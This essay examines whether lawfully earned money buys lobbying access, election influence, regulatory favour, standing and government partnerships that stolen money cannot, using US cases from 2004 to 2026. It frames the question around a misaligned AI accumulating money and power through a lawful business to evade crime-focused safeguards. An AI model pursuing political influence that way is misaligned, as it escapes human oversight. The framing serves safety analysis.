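# Does Lawfully Earned Money Buy Political Influence That Stolen Money Cannot? Cases and Their Bearing on AI-Controlled Companies

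## What money buys in politics and what changes when it is stolen

Many people and companies in the United States legally spend money to influence government. They hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising, give to universities and museums, and sell the government things it needs. Someone who got rich by theft or fraud can try to do the same, but their money may not buy as much influence.

Suppose two actors each hold a billion dollars. The first has lawful wealth, meaning it earned the money from sales, through activity the law permits, and holds it openly in its own name. The second has illicit wealth, meaning it got the money by theft, fraud or some other crime, whether or not anybody else knows. What can the first actor buy that the second cannot?

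The answer matters to people who work on AI safety because they worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. If such a system sought power, money would help, and it could get money by stealing or by running a lawful business. If lawful wealth buys influence that stolen wealth cannot, the lawful business is the more dangerous route in at least that respect, and safeguards that detect only crime would miss it. The evidence so far comes from humans and their companies, and whether it applies to an AI is a separate question.

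### Five goods and their sellers

"Influence" is too vague to price, so it helps to split it into five goods. The word "goods" is a little loose, because an official who literally sold a decision would be taking a bribe.

The most straightforward thing money buys is lobbying, meaning paid and usually registered attempts to persuade lawmakers or officials on a decision. A lobbying firm's clients mostly get access, the chance to put their case to an official in person, which doesn't guarantee the decision they want. A firm that knowingly takes criminal money risks prosecution, and even one that takes it unknowingly risks losing the access to officials that its business depends on.

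More groups sell influence over elections: candidates' campaigns, party committees, and Super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. If they take stolen money, they risk a scandal mid-race and having to repay money they have already spent.

No one can lawfully sell favorable regulation. Lawmakers and agencies supply it, and technical information, legal argument, political pressure and the prospect of a later job can all sway them, but each of these costs money to produce. When this goes on long enough, the result is regulatory capture, in which an industry's own actions steadily turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's stronger claim, from 1971, that regulation "is acquired by the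 industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." The Boeing case, discussed later, tests this claim. An official who bends a rule for a company that turns out to be a criminal front may lose their career. A more basic problem for a thief who has only cash is that no regulator relies on the thief's information for daily work.

Public standing means that the public, experts and officials treat someone as respectable and worth hearing. Museums, universities and charities in effect sell this standing when they accept a gift and lend the donor their good reputation, which they risk losing.

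In a government partnership, the agency is formally the buyer, but it also comes to depend on the company. An agency that relies on one supplier has to keep that supplier content, and if prosecutors freeze the supplier's assets, the agency may lose a service it cannot easily replace. Cash alone gives a company little influence here, because the agency wants a product that works.

### What criminal money runs into

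A thief who wants to buy political influence first has to get past a bank, because lobbying firms and campaigns expect a transfer from an account, and the bank has to know whose account it is. A 2016 rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. In February 2026, FinCEN loosened the rule so that banks no longer have to repeat the check each time the same company opens another account. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, they must still do it when a company opens its first account and when they learn facts that cast doubt on earlier information. A bank can also ask where a large deposit came from. A company with real customers can answer quickly by showing its invoices, but a thief would have to make up both the customers and the invoices.

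Section 1957 of the federal criminal code, as printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to knowingly carry out a bank transaction of more than $10,000 in property that derives from any of a long list of crimes. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, and a court may impose a fine of up to twice the sum involved. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the money came from a crime, but not that the defendant knew the crime was on the list. The offense covers people who receive the money as well as the thief, so a lobbyist who banks a $50,000 retainer knowing it was stolen has committed it. Congress made an exception for transactions necessary to preserve a person's constitutional right to a defense lawyer, but no equivalent exception for lobbyists.

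A recipient who did not know the money was stolen does not violate section 1957 but may still have to give it back. R. Allen Stanford ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. It raised more than $7 billion and ran from at least 1999 until it collapsed in February 2009. Between February 2000 and May 2008, Stanford, his finance chief and his companies made 49 contributions to five national party committees, two Democratic and three Republican. The itemized contributions total about $1.6 million. After the collapse, a court-appointed receiver sued the committees for the money, and a federal appeals court held that the receiver was entitled to it.

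Courts presume that payments out of a Ponzi scheme are fraudulent, because the scheme is insolvent from its first day, and a recipient who gave nothing of reasonably equivalent value in return may have to give the money back. As Dennis (2013) recounted in *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, Inc*, the committees had not tried to show that they gave such value. It is hard to see how they could have, since claiming to have given Stanford several hundred thousand dollars' worth of something would have come close to describing a bribe. A lobbying firm is probably better placed, since it did work for its fee. A charity is in much the same position as a campaign, and Dennis took the presumption about Ponzi payments from an earlier case in which the American Cancer Society was a party.

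The committees also argued that the receiver had sued too late, because the gifts had always been on the public record. The court answered that the record showed the gifts but not the fraud. Some people at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had suspected a Ponzi scheme, but no outsider could have proved one without an expert's examination of the companies' books. Eight years of disclosure therefore did nothing to stop the gifts. The court ruled in March 2013, almost five years after the last gift. It could return the money to Stanford's victims, but it could not undo any effect the gifts had had on elections.

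The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator of campaign finance, explains how campaigns must screen contributions in *Handling a questionable contribution*. A committee's treasurer must examine every contribution. The committee has ten days to return a doubtful one or deposit it unspent, and thirty days from receipt to confirm that it is legal or refund it. If new information later shows that a contribution was illegal, the committee has thirty days from the discovery to get rid of the money. If its account is empty, it must use the next funds it receives.

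### The rules on campaign money and lobbying

In that procedure, "illegal" covers only gifts that exceed the limits and gifts from prohibited sources. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* lists the sources that federal candidates must refuse: corporations, labor unions, federal contractors, foreign nationals, and anyone who gives in another person's name. The corporate ban applies even to an incorporated corner grocery, whose owner must give from a personal account. The foreign ban is wider than the rest because it extends to state and local elections and to independent spending. The ban on giving in another's name targets straw donors, who lend their names to someone else's contribution. A company also violates it by paying employees bonuses to cover their donations.

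Nothing on the list concerns how a donor got the money. A US citizen who made a fortune by fraud is not a prohibited source for that reason alone. The money's origin matters only under separate laws on criminal proceeds and fraudulent transfers, and those laws can't be enforced until someone discovers where the money came from.

Companies have had a much larger channel since 2010, when the Supreme Court, in *Citizens United v. FEC*, freed them to pay for election spending that they do not coordinate with a candidate. They still cannot give money to a federal candidate, but most can give any amount to a Super PAC. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC* lists the exceptions as foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. The contractor exception applies to the company, but its owner can still give as an individual, so in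 practice it does not force a choice between government partnership and election influence.

The Court loosened the rules again on June 30, 2026, when *NRSC v. FEC* struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The six conservative justices were in the majority and the three liberals dissented, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) summarizes the opinion as saying that the only corruption that can justify a limit on campaign money is quid pro quo corruption, a contribution in exchange for an official act. The Court refused to count a donor's "undue influence" as a reason. Congress therefore cannot use campaign finance limits to prevent the gratitude that a large lawful donor earns from an officeholder.

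Lobbying law requires disclosure but doesn't limit spending. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist, roughly, as someone whose paid work for a client includes more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register for each client from which it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 in a quarter. Registrants then file quarterly reports listing the client, the lobbyists, the issues, the chambers and agencies lobbied, and the income or expenses.

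A 2018 amendment also requires lobbyists to report their own convictions for bribery, embezzlement, fraud, money laundering and similar crimes, but it does not require those convicted to stop lobbying. Nor does it require lobbyists to report a client's convictions or how the client made its money.

### Where disclosure fails

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, sampled 101 quarterly lobbying reports and estimated in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of such filings. But Congress did not ask GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, and a client with something to hide would presumably prefer to hire one of them. Enforcement is modest. Congressional officers have referred 12,391 missing reports from the filing years 2016 to 2025 to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, and lobbyists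 had filed about 46 percent of them by December 2025. The office assigns one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals to this work and calls in prosecutors as needed.

Campaign disclosure has a bigger gap. A nonprofit can spend on politics or give to a Super PAC, and the public record then names the nonprofit but not its donors. Critics call this "dark money". In 2020, opponents of a nominee to the FEC objected that he had defended groups that use loopholes to keep their donors secret, according to AllSides' *The FEC is back, but challenges await the divided commission* (2020).

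Shell companies, which exist on paper and do little or no business, work in a similar way, and their owners have recently become harder to identify. A 2021 law, the Corporate Transparency Act, required most companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. Supporters said the reports would help the authorities uncover abuses such as money laundering, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently ended the requirement for US companies. It will also delete what US owners had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Identifying a company's owners now depends more on the check a bank makes when the company first opens an account with it.

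The FEC can do little about the violations it does see, because enforcement actions need the approval of four commissioners and it has had fewer than four since the end of April 2025. Only two remain. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, put the backlog at more than 300 cases on December 2, 2026, with nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for bringing a case. A Senate committee had approved two nominees the day before, so the FEC may soon have four commissioners again. In the meantime, the Justice Department can still prosecute campaign finance crimes (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*).

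### Three kinds of money and two hypotheses

All of these checks depend on what somebody knows, so I divide the money into three kinds: money its owner earned lawfully, stolen money that the recipient believes is lawful, as the party committees believed Stanford's was, and criminal money that the recipient knows is criminal. Section 1957 separates the last two, making the same payment an ordinary donation or a federal crime depending on what the recipient knew.

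Comparing the three kinds of money can test two rival hypotheses. The first is that legality itself matters. A lawful business has staff, customers, a product and books that pass an audit, and these may account for much of its influence. The second is that only the appearance of legality matters, because sellers of influence respond to what they believe about a buyer. If the second is right, stolen money that passes as earned should buy all five goods at the usual price until someone exposes it. If the first is right, such money should buy less even before then, at least for goods like government partnership that take more than cash. Both hypotheses predict that money everyone knows to be criminal will buy less, so evidence that it buys as much as the other two kinds would count against both.

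The hypothesis that Stanford's case supports depends largely on the period examined. For eight years, recipients accepted his contributions like anyone else's, which favors the appearance hypothesis. Then the receiver sought to recover the money, a risk that recipients of an honest donor's money do not face. There is also a confound that no choice of cases fully removes, because an actor that earned a billion dollars from sales also has a company, and officials may want to hear from the company regardless of the money.

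## Lobbying: the US tax holiday of 2004

Outsiders can rarely measure what a company gains from lobbying, because a law's benefits usually arrive over many years and tax returns are confidential. The best-known exception is a tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. Each company could use it for only one year, and those that did reported the sums in their audited accounts, so researchers could compare the tax each company saved with what it had spent on lobbying.

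### How the companies won it

In 2004 the United States taxed its companies on profits earned anywhere in the world, at a top rate of 35 percent, but it collected the tax on most foreign profits only when a company brought them home. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2009) gives the example of a company that earned $100 abroad and paid $20 in tax there. The company owed the United States another $15, but only once it brought the money home. The 2004 tax holiday let companies deduct 85 percent of the money they brought home, which cut the $15 to $2.25 and the top rate on that money from 35 percent to 5.25 percent.

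Multinationals had wanted a tax holiday like this for years. The Senate put an early version into its May 2003 tax bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Exemption for Repatriated Foreign Earnings*, but it did not become law. A trade dispute then gave them another chance. The World Trade Organization had ruled that a US subsidy for exporters was illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began charging a 5 percent tariff on the goods concerned, which would rise by one percentage point a month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how lobbyists competed over how to use that money. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and the drugmaker Eli Lilly, formed a coalition to ask for the tax holiday,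 and a second coalition with over thirty members supported them. Exporters with little business abroad asked instead for a tax deduction on domestic manufacturing. Congress enacted both the tax holiday and the deduction.

The multinationals argued publicly that the tax holiday would create jobs, and members of Congress predicted more than 500,000 in two years. But the White House's Council of Economic Advisers said the holiday "would not produce any substantial economic benefits." The companies could not give money to candidates themselves, but their political action committees could. Those committees gave $20.7 million to members of Congress's two tax-writing committees in 2003–2004, up from $16.6 million in 2000–2001.

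According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011), 843 companies brought home $312 billion at the low rate, and five of them accounted for more than a quarter of it. Each company needed a plan, approved by its chief executive and its board, for investing the money in the United States. It could not spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or executive pay, but it did not have to track where the money went. Dharmapala and colleagues found that each extra dollar brought home was associated with 79 cents more in buybacks and 15 cents more in dividends. They found no increase in investment or employment, even among the companies that had lobbied for the holiday by promising more of both. The fifteen companies that brought home the most cut 20,931 US jobs between 2004 and 2007.

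### The 220-to-1 return

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated the return companies earned on lobbying for the tax holiday. They found 496 companies that reported using the holiday and used lobbying disclosures to identify 93 that had lobbied for it. According to draft figures reprinted in a blog post, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), the 93 companies spent $282.7 million on lobbying, brought home $208 billion (70 percent of the total) and saved $62.5 billion in tax. They therefore saved $221 for every dollar spent, a profit of $220, or 22,000 percent. Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

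The division is correct, but it credits the lobbying with every dollar of tax saved, and that is hard to believe.

The estimate of the tax saving is probably too high. It equals 30 percent of the money brought home, which is about right only if the companies would otherwise have brought all of it home and paid the full 35 percent, with no credit for foreign tax. But Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that only about $100 billion would have come home without the holiday, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The tax saved on that amount is at most about $30 billion. If the 93 companies had 70 percent of that saving, their return falls to about $74 per dollar. This leaves out whatever they gained by bringing the rest home at the lower rate, so the true figure is probably between $74 and $221, less an allowance for foreign tax they had already paid.

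About 400 free riders also used the holiday without lobbying for it, and they brought home some $90 billion. Any company with the right kind of foreign profits could use the law, so Eli Lilly would quite possibly have saved the same $2 billion if it had spent nothing. The average return is everything the companies gained divided by everything they spent. But a company deciding how much to spend needs to know the marginal return, which is what one more dollar of lobbying adds. For one member of a coalition of fifty, the marginal return could be close to zero even if the average is 220 to 1.

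Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the marginal return more closely, using data on 511 politically active multinationals. A company expecting to bring a lot of money home has more reason to lobby, so the two would be correlated even if lobbying achieved nothing. To address this, they used an instrument, which is something that affects how much a company lobbies but should not directly affect how much money it brings home. Their instrument was how conservative the company's closest ally in Congress was, on the theory that a conservative already likes tax cuts and needs less persuading. For a company of median size, each $1 million increase in lobbying over the previous two years was associated with $32.35 million in tax saved. When they used the total amount of lobbying instead of the increase, each $1 million was associated with $7.21 million in tax saved.

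The lower figure deserves more weight because the instrument used to calculate the higher one predicted lobbying too weakly to pass the usual statistical test. Even $7 per dollar is a return most businesses never see. But neither figure solves the free-rider problem, because both depend on how much money each company brought home, and the law let companies bring money home whether or not they had lobbied.

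The last problem is selection. Nobody can calculate the tax saved under a law that did not pass, so a study like this one can only be done on a success. The Senate voted down a second holiday in 2009. WRVO (2011), a public radio station, reported that Apple, Google and Cisco had hired 160 lobbyists to try again, along with a former chief of staff to the chairman of the Senate's tax-writing committee. The new coalition spent $760,000 and stopped in March 2012 without winning a holiday. Citizens for Tax Justice, which opposed the holiday, noted that the campaign had "once seemed unstoppable." George, writing for MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, counted $950 million that 20 multinationals spent on influencing the federal government between 2008 and the tax overhaul of 2017, from which they again stood to gain. Much of that money went to other issues, but a fair estimate of the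 return would have to include what the companies spent on lobbying for a holiday in the years when they failed. Mazza himself told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the 2004 return was normal.

### Why companies do not spend more

Companies don't keep increasing their lobbying until the return falls to an ordinary level, as they would if each dollar reliably earned $220. At least half of the companies that Chen and colleagues studied reported no lobbying spending in 2003–2004, although all of them had foreign operations and a political action committee. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder raised this puzzle in a 2003 paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, which Chen and colleagues quote on the "astronomically high average rates of return" that political spending seems to earn. Much of the evidence for those returns was crude, and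 some of it simply compared total government spending with companies' total political spending.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, suggests an answer to the puzzle. Kang collected 538 energy policies from bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008, including the many that died in committee. Congress enacted 45 of them. Lobbying reports don't show how much a client spent on each policy, so Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each decide how much to spend for or against a policy, and fitted it to the data. On average, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of becoming law by about 0.05 of a percentage point. Yet the coalitions' average return, after costs, was between 137 and 152 percent.

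Both results can be true because the policies are worth so much. Suppose a tax credit is worth $500 million to a group of companies and has an 8 percent chance of passing. Spending $200,000 on lobbying raises the chance to 8.1 percent. That increase is worth $500,000 (0.1 percent of $500 million), so the group has an expected profit of $300,000, or 150 percent, even though its lobbying will change the outcome only once in a thousand tries. If the credit passes, anyone who divides $500 million by $200,000 will report a return of $2,500 per dollar.

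The same arithmetic works for 2004. If the holiday was worth $62.5 billion to the 93 companies, their $282.7 million in lobbying had to raise the chance of passage by only about half a percentage point to pay for itself. The 220-to-1 figure is right only if lobbying raised the chance from zero to 100 percent, and the Senate's vote for an early version in 2003 suggests that the chance was already well above zero.

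Kang's estimates also suggest that companies stop spending because additional money has less effect. In the most favorable case, the first $66,000 spent in support of a policy raises its chance by 0.017 of a percentage point, and $3 million raises it by 0.05, so spending about 45 times as much only triples the effect. Opponents seem to get more for their money, since $3 million against a policy can lower its chance by about 1.2 points, but that estimate is very uncertain and the advantage may disappear in a different version of the model. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes some supporting evidence from a 2009 climate bill, where lobbying by the companies that expected to lose money was more effective.

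Kang's analysis is limited to what happens to policies once they are in a bill. Lobbyists may have the most effect earlier, by influencing which policies go into the bill. The multinationals did roughly that in 2004, when Congress had $50 billion to reassign and no settled plan for it, so their effect may have been much larger than the energy companies' usually was.

### Do donors get meetings more easily?

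None of these studies shows what happens between the payment and the vote. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied one step in between, getting a meeting. By one count they cite, more than three-quarters of earlier research on campaign money was inconclusive or contradictory, largely because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and would have met them anyway.

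They avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked each of 191 House offices, all of the same party, to meet with around a dozen local CREDO members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given to political campaigns, but only a random third of the offices got an email describing them as "local campaign donors." The rest got the same email calling them "local constituents." The email asked for a meeting with the member of Congress or, if that wasn't possible, a senior aide.

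| Most senior person the office offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of some kind, but far more likely to be offered one with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. Eight of the 64 offices in the donor group offered such a meeting, against three of the other 127, so the percentages are based on small numbers. A difference that large would rarely happen by chance, though the evidence is weaker for meetings with members alone.

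The experiment covered one organization, one party and one bill, and measured only access. Nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, the same share of each experimental group, but that is too few to show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Some offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill. But the treatment was very mild, since the email did not claim that anyone had given to that particular legislator. Someone who writes large checks and knows the legislator personally presumably gets better access.

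CREDO did not give the offices the donors' names before the meetings, so staff could not have checked who the donors were or how they had made their money. Staff acted on one word in an email, as the appearance hypothesis predicts, at least for access. A thief who passes as an ordinary donor should get the same treatment.

### What a thief could not have bought

The companies that asked for the tax holiday had to hire registered lobbyists and appear by name in public filings. A thief with a respectable-looking company could have done both, and the same lobbying firms might well have taken the job.

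But a tax cut is worth nothing to someone who owes no tax. To gain from the holiday, a thief would have needed to own a foreign subsidiary, record the stolen money as its profit, and then pay tax on it. Above $500 million, the amount a company could bring home at the reduced rate depended mostly on foreign profits it had already reported in audited accounts by the middle of 2003. Someone with a newly stolen billion dollars in 2004 would therefore probably have been too late to bring home more than $500 million at that rate. An established fraudulent company with convincing accounts might have qualified, and by paying 5.25 percent in tax it could have laundered its money cheaply, because its tax record would have shown the money as foreign profit.

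Having lawfully earned money was not enough to benefit from the tax holiday either. The benefit went to owners of large multinational businesses with profits held abroad. Of the 27 million businesses in the United States, almost 10,000 had foreign subsidiaries and could have qualified, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). A billionaire who had earned a fortune lawfully but kept it all in a domestic bank account would have gained as little as a thief. This supports a modified form of the first hypothesis, because much of the value of lobbying depends on the business the lobbying is for, and stealing money does not provide such a business.

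A thief has a stake in some laws, especially those on fraud and money laundering, but lobbying to weaken them requires filing a public report that lists the issue next to the client's name.

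## Elections: crypto and AI companies' spending in the United States, 2024–2026

Lobbyists have to work with whichever lawmakers voters elect, but a company that spends on elections can try to change who those lawmakers are or make them worry about keeping their seats. The cryptocurrency and AI industries tried both between 2024 and 2026. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $132.9 million on the 2024 elections. In the 2026 midterms, crypto and AI super PACs together spent about $250 million, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by Molly White, a technology writer who tracks this spending through FEC filings. Nobody has shown that any of the money was stolen, so these elections are a fair test of what lawful wealth can do.

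### Fairshake's method

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC. Its backers include Coinbase, a crypto exchange, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto. It works through two affiliates, one for each party. Sledge described its model in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) as collecting a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who oppose the regulation the companies want, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties.

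The crypto industry's election ads are mostly about other issues. In 2024 its super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars in battleground races and avoided mentioning crypto, Fortune (2024) noted. The industry's 2026 ads did not argue for crypto either, according to Semafor's *The year tech started losing*. This makes sense if few voters choose a senator based on crypto policy. An ad about jobs or the border may move more votes, and the lawmakers watching the race know who paid for it and why.

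Much of the giving goes to candidates who are already likely to win. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, and forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Thirty-two of the 39 were incumbents. White argues that gifts to near-certain winners buy or reward loyalty and raise the super PACs' win rate. The gifts may also buy access. In the CREDO experiment, the word "donors" in an email made senior officials more available, and spending $150,000 on a member's race is a stronger sign of support than that word.

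The largest sums go into defeating opponents, partly to frighten other politicians. Suppose a super PAC has $100 million and needs $10 million to endanger one seat. It can attack only ten members of Congress, but if nobody knows which ten, all 535 have a reason not to offend it. If the threat works, the super PAC doesn't have to spend the money.

Fairshake's best example was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat and crypto critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on the Ohio race in 2024, nearly a third of their spending that year, and Brown lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

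It is doubtful that crypto spending ended Brown's career in 2024. He lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by about eleven, so he ran well ahead of his party and might easily have lost without the spending against him. But the spending can still threaten other lawmakers if they think it might have caused his defeat.

A thief whose money passed as earned could have copied most of this. Television stations sell airtime to anyone who can pay, and the method does not require a particular kind of business, unlike the 2004 tax holiday. The threat is harder to copy, because it works only if lawmakers know who is making it and expect the money to be there again in two years. Fairshake can advertise how much money it has, but a thief who did so would invite questions about its source, and might be gone by the next election, like FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder made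 political donations with customers' money.

### Did the money produce the GENIUS Act?

In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law requires issuers to back their tokens with safe assets such as cash and short-term government debt. In return, they get the clear legal status the industry had wanted for years. The law came eight months after the election, but that timing does not by itself show that Fairshake was responsible for it.

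One way the money could have done this is by changing who sat in the Senate, which passed the bill by 68 votes to 30. In Ohio, it may have helped replace Brown, a likely opponent, with a supporter. In Michigan and Arizona, crypto super PACs spent about $10 million in each race to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both voted for the bill, but the Republicans they beat would very likely have voted for it too. So the spending in these three races probably changed one vote at most, and the bill had several more votes than the 60 it needed to end debate. Republicans won 53 seats, so they would have taken over the chair of the Banking Committee even if Brown had won.

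The spending more plausibly influenced votes through fear and gratitude. Fifty Republicans voted for the bill, so its supporters needed at least ten Democrats to get past a filibuster, and 18 voted yes. Some of them may have been thinking of the Ohio race, but a roll call can't separate that motive from their other reasons for voting yes. The president was pushing for the bill, and a Democrat could honestly believe that stablecoins would spread anyway and were safer with rules than without them.

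The industry's next bill, the Clarity Act, would have set rules for the wider market in digital assets. The Senate blocked it in September 2026, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). It failed even though the super PACs had raised roughly $260 million for the midterms, far more than they spent in 2024, and lawmakers still remembered Brown's defeat. This suggests that the threat of spending is not enough to pass a law. Crypto's money may well have added Democratic votes to the GENIUS Act, but there is no good evidence that the law would have failed without it.

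### Two AI networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC for AI companies and their investors, registered in August 2025. It closely followed Fairshake's model and shared some of its donors. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that works for stricter campaign finance enforcement, listed the donations in a complaint to the FEC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and their firm had given another $50 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity had given $100,000. These donations totaled just over $125 million by the end of April 2026.

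Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI and one national framework that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge.

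Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, appeared a few months later. It too has an arm for each party. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave it $20 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit that pays for its policy work with one donor's money has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns.

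Crypto had no comparable opponent in 2024. A lawmaker who angered Fairshake could expect millions of dollars in attack ads and little help from anyone else in the industry. A lawmaker who angers one of the AI networks may win the other's support, which should make lawmakers less afraid of either network.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where money probably has more effect because turnout is lower, voters can't use party labels to choose, and some candidates are almost unknown. In one crowded Texas race, American Mission spent about $747,000 on a Republican named Gober and paid for nearly half the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won the nomination. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who finished the first count little more than 1,000 votes ahead. The money could have decided a race that close,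 but so could many other factors.

But the networks also tended to support candidates who were already winning. Fox News reported that Leading the Future was putting $1.5 million into three primaries in reliably Republican districts, and Trump had already endorsed its candidate in two of them.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to follow safety documentation rules. He was already running for Congress when the governor signed it in December 2025. His district, New York's 12th, is in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win in November. Leading the Future set out to defeat him in the June 2026 primary.

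By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, for or against Bores. Most of the money spent on his race supported him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million. Other groups also spent money on the race. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the total in his favor at nearly $19 million from three AI-focused super PACs.

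Bores lost. He came a close second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores lost even though his supporters in the AI industry outspent his opponents there by about two to one, which suggests that money did not decide the primary. Leading the Future can't easily take credit for the result either. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) quoted a critic who argued that the backlash against the attack ads had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat, and who pointed out that the network did not celebrate his defeat. Asked about it, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Bores told a reporter that the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics. Each of them has an obvious interest in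 their own version, and we can't test how the primary would have gone without the ads.

Leading the Future also didn't get a lawmaker who was friendlier to its cause, because Lasher had run on AI safety too. But its spending may have warned other lawmakers that sponsoring an AI bill can bring $8 million in attacks. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes the view that for many candidates "it is going to be easier to say nothing." This quotation is weak evidence of deterrence, but deterrence is the purpose of such spending, and it would be hard to detect because no one records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

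The same legislator also knows that Bores's supporters spent at least $15 million defending him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. They failed at that too. Fortune concluded that AI companies had so far got very little from 35 elections, though Kovacevich thought it too early to call any of the strategies a success or a failure.

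### The November 2026 results

After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the same races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had gone to the losing side.

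The headline win rate is misleading because most of the candidates Fairshake backed were favorites. A super PAC that backed the same 74 favorites and chose sides in the other 18 races by coin toss would win nine of those on average, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90 percent. Fairshake did about as well, winning 84 out of 92 by White's count. It could have raised its win rate further just by writing small checks to more candidates who were going to win.

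White's breakdown of all crypto and AI super PAC spending, made on the morning of the election, shows that measuring in dollars gives a different result.

| Type of contest | Number of contests | Share of contests | Money spent | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for the side the money helped | 105 | 61% | $43.9 million | 18% |
| That side likely to win | 20 | 12% | $25.0 million | 10% |
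| Competitive | 44 | 26% | $179.9 million | 72% |
| That side the underdog | 2 | 1% | $0.7 million | under 1% |

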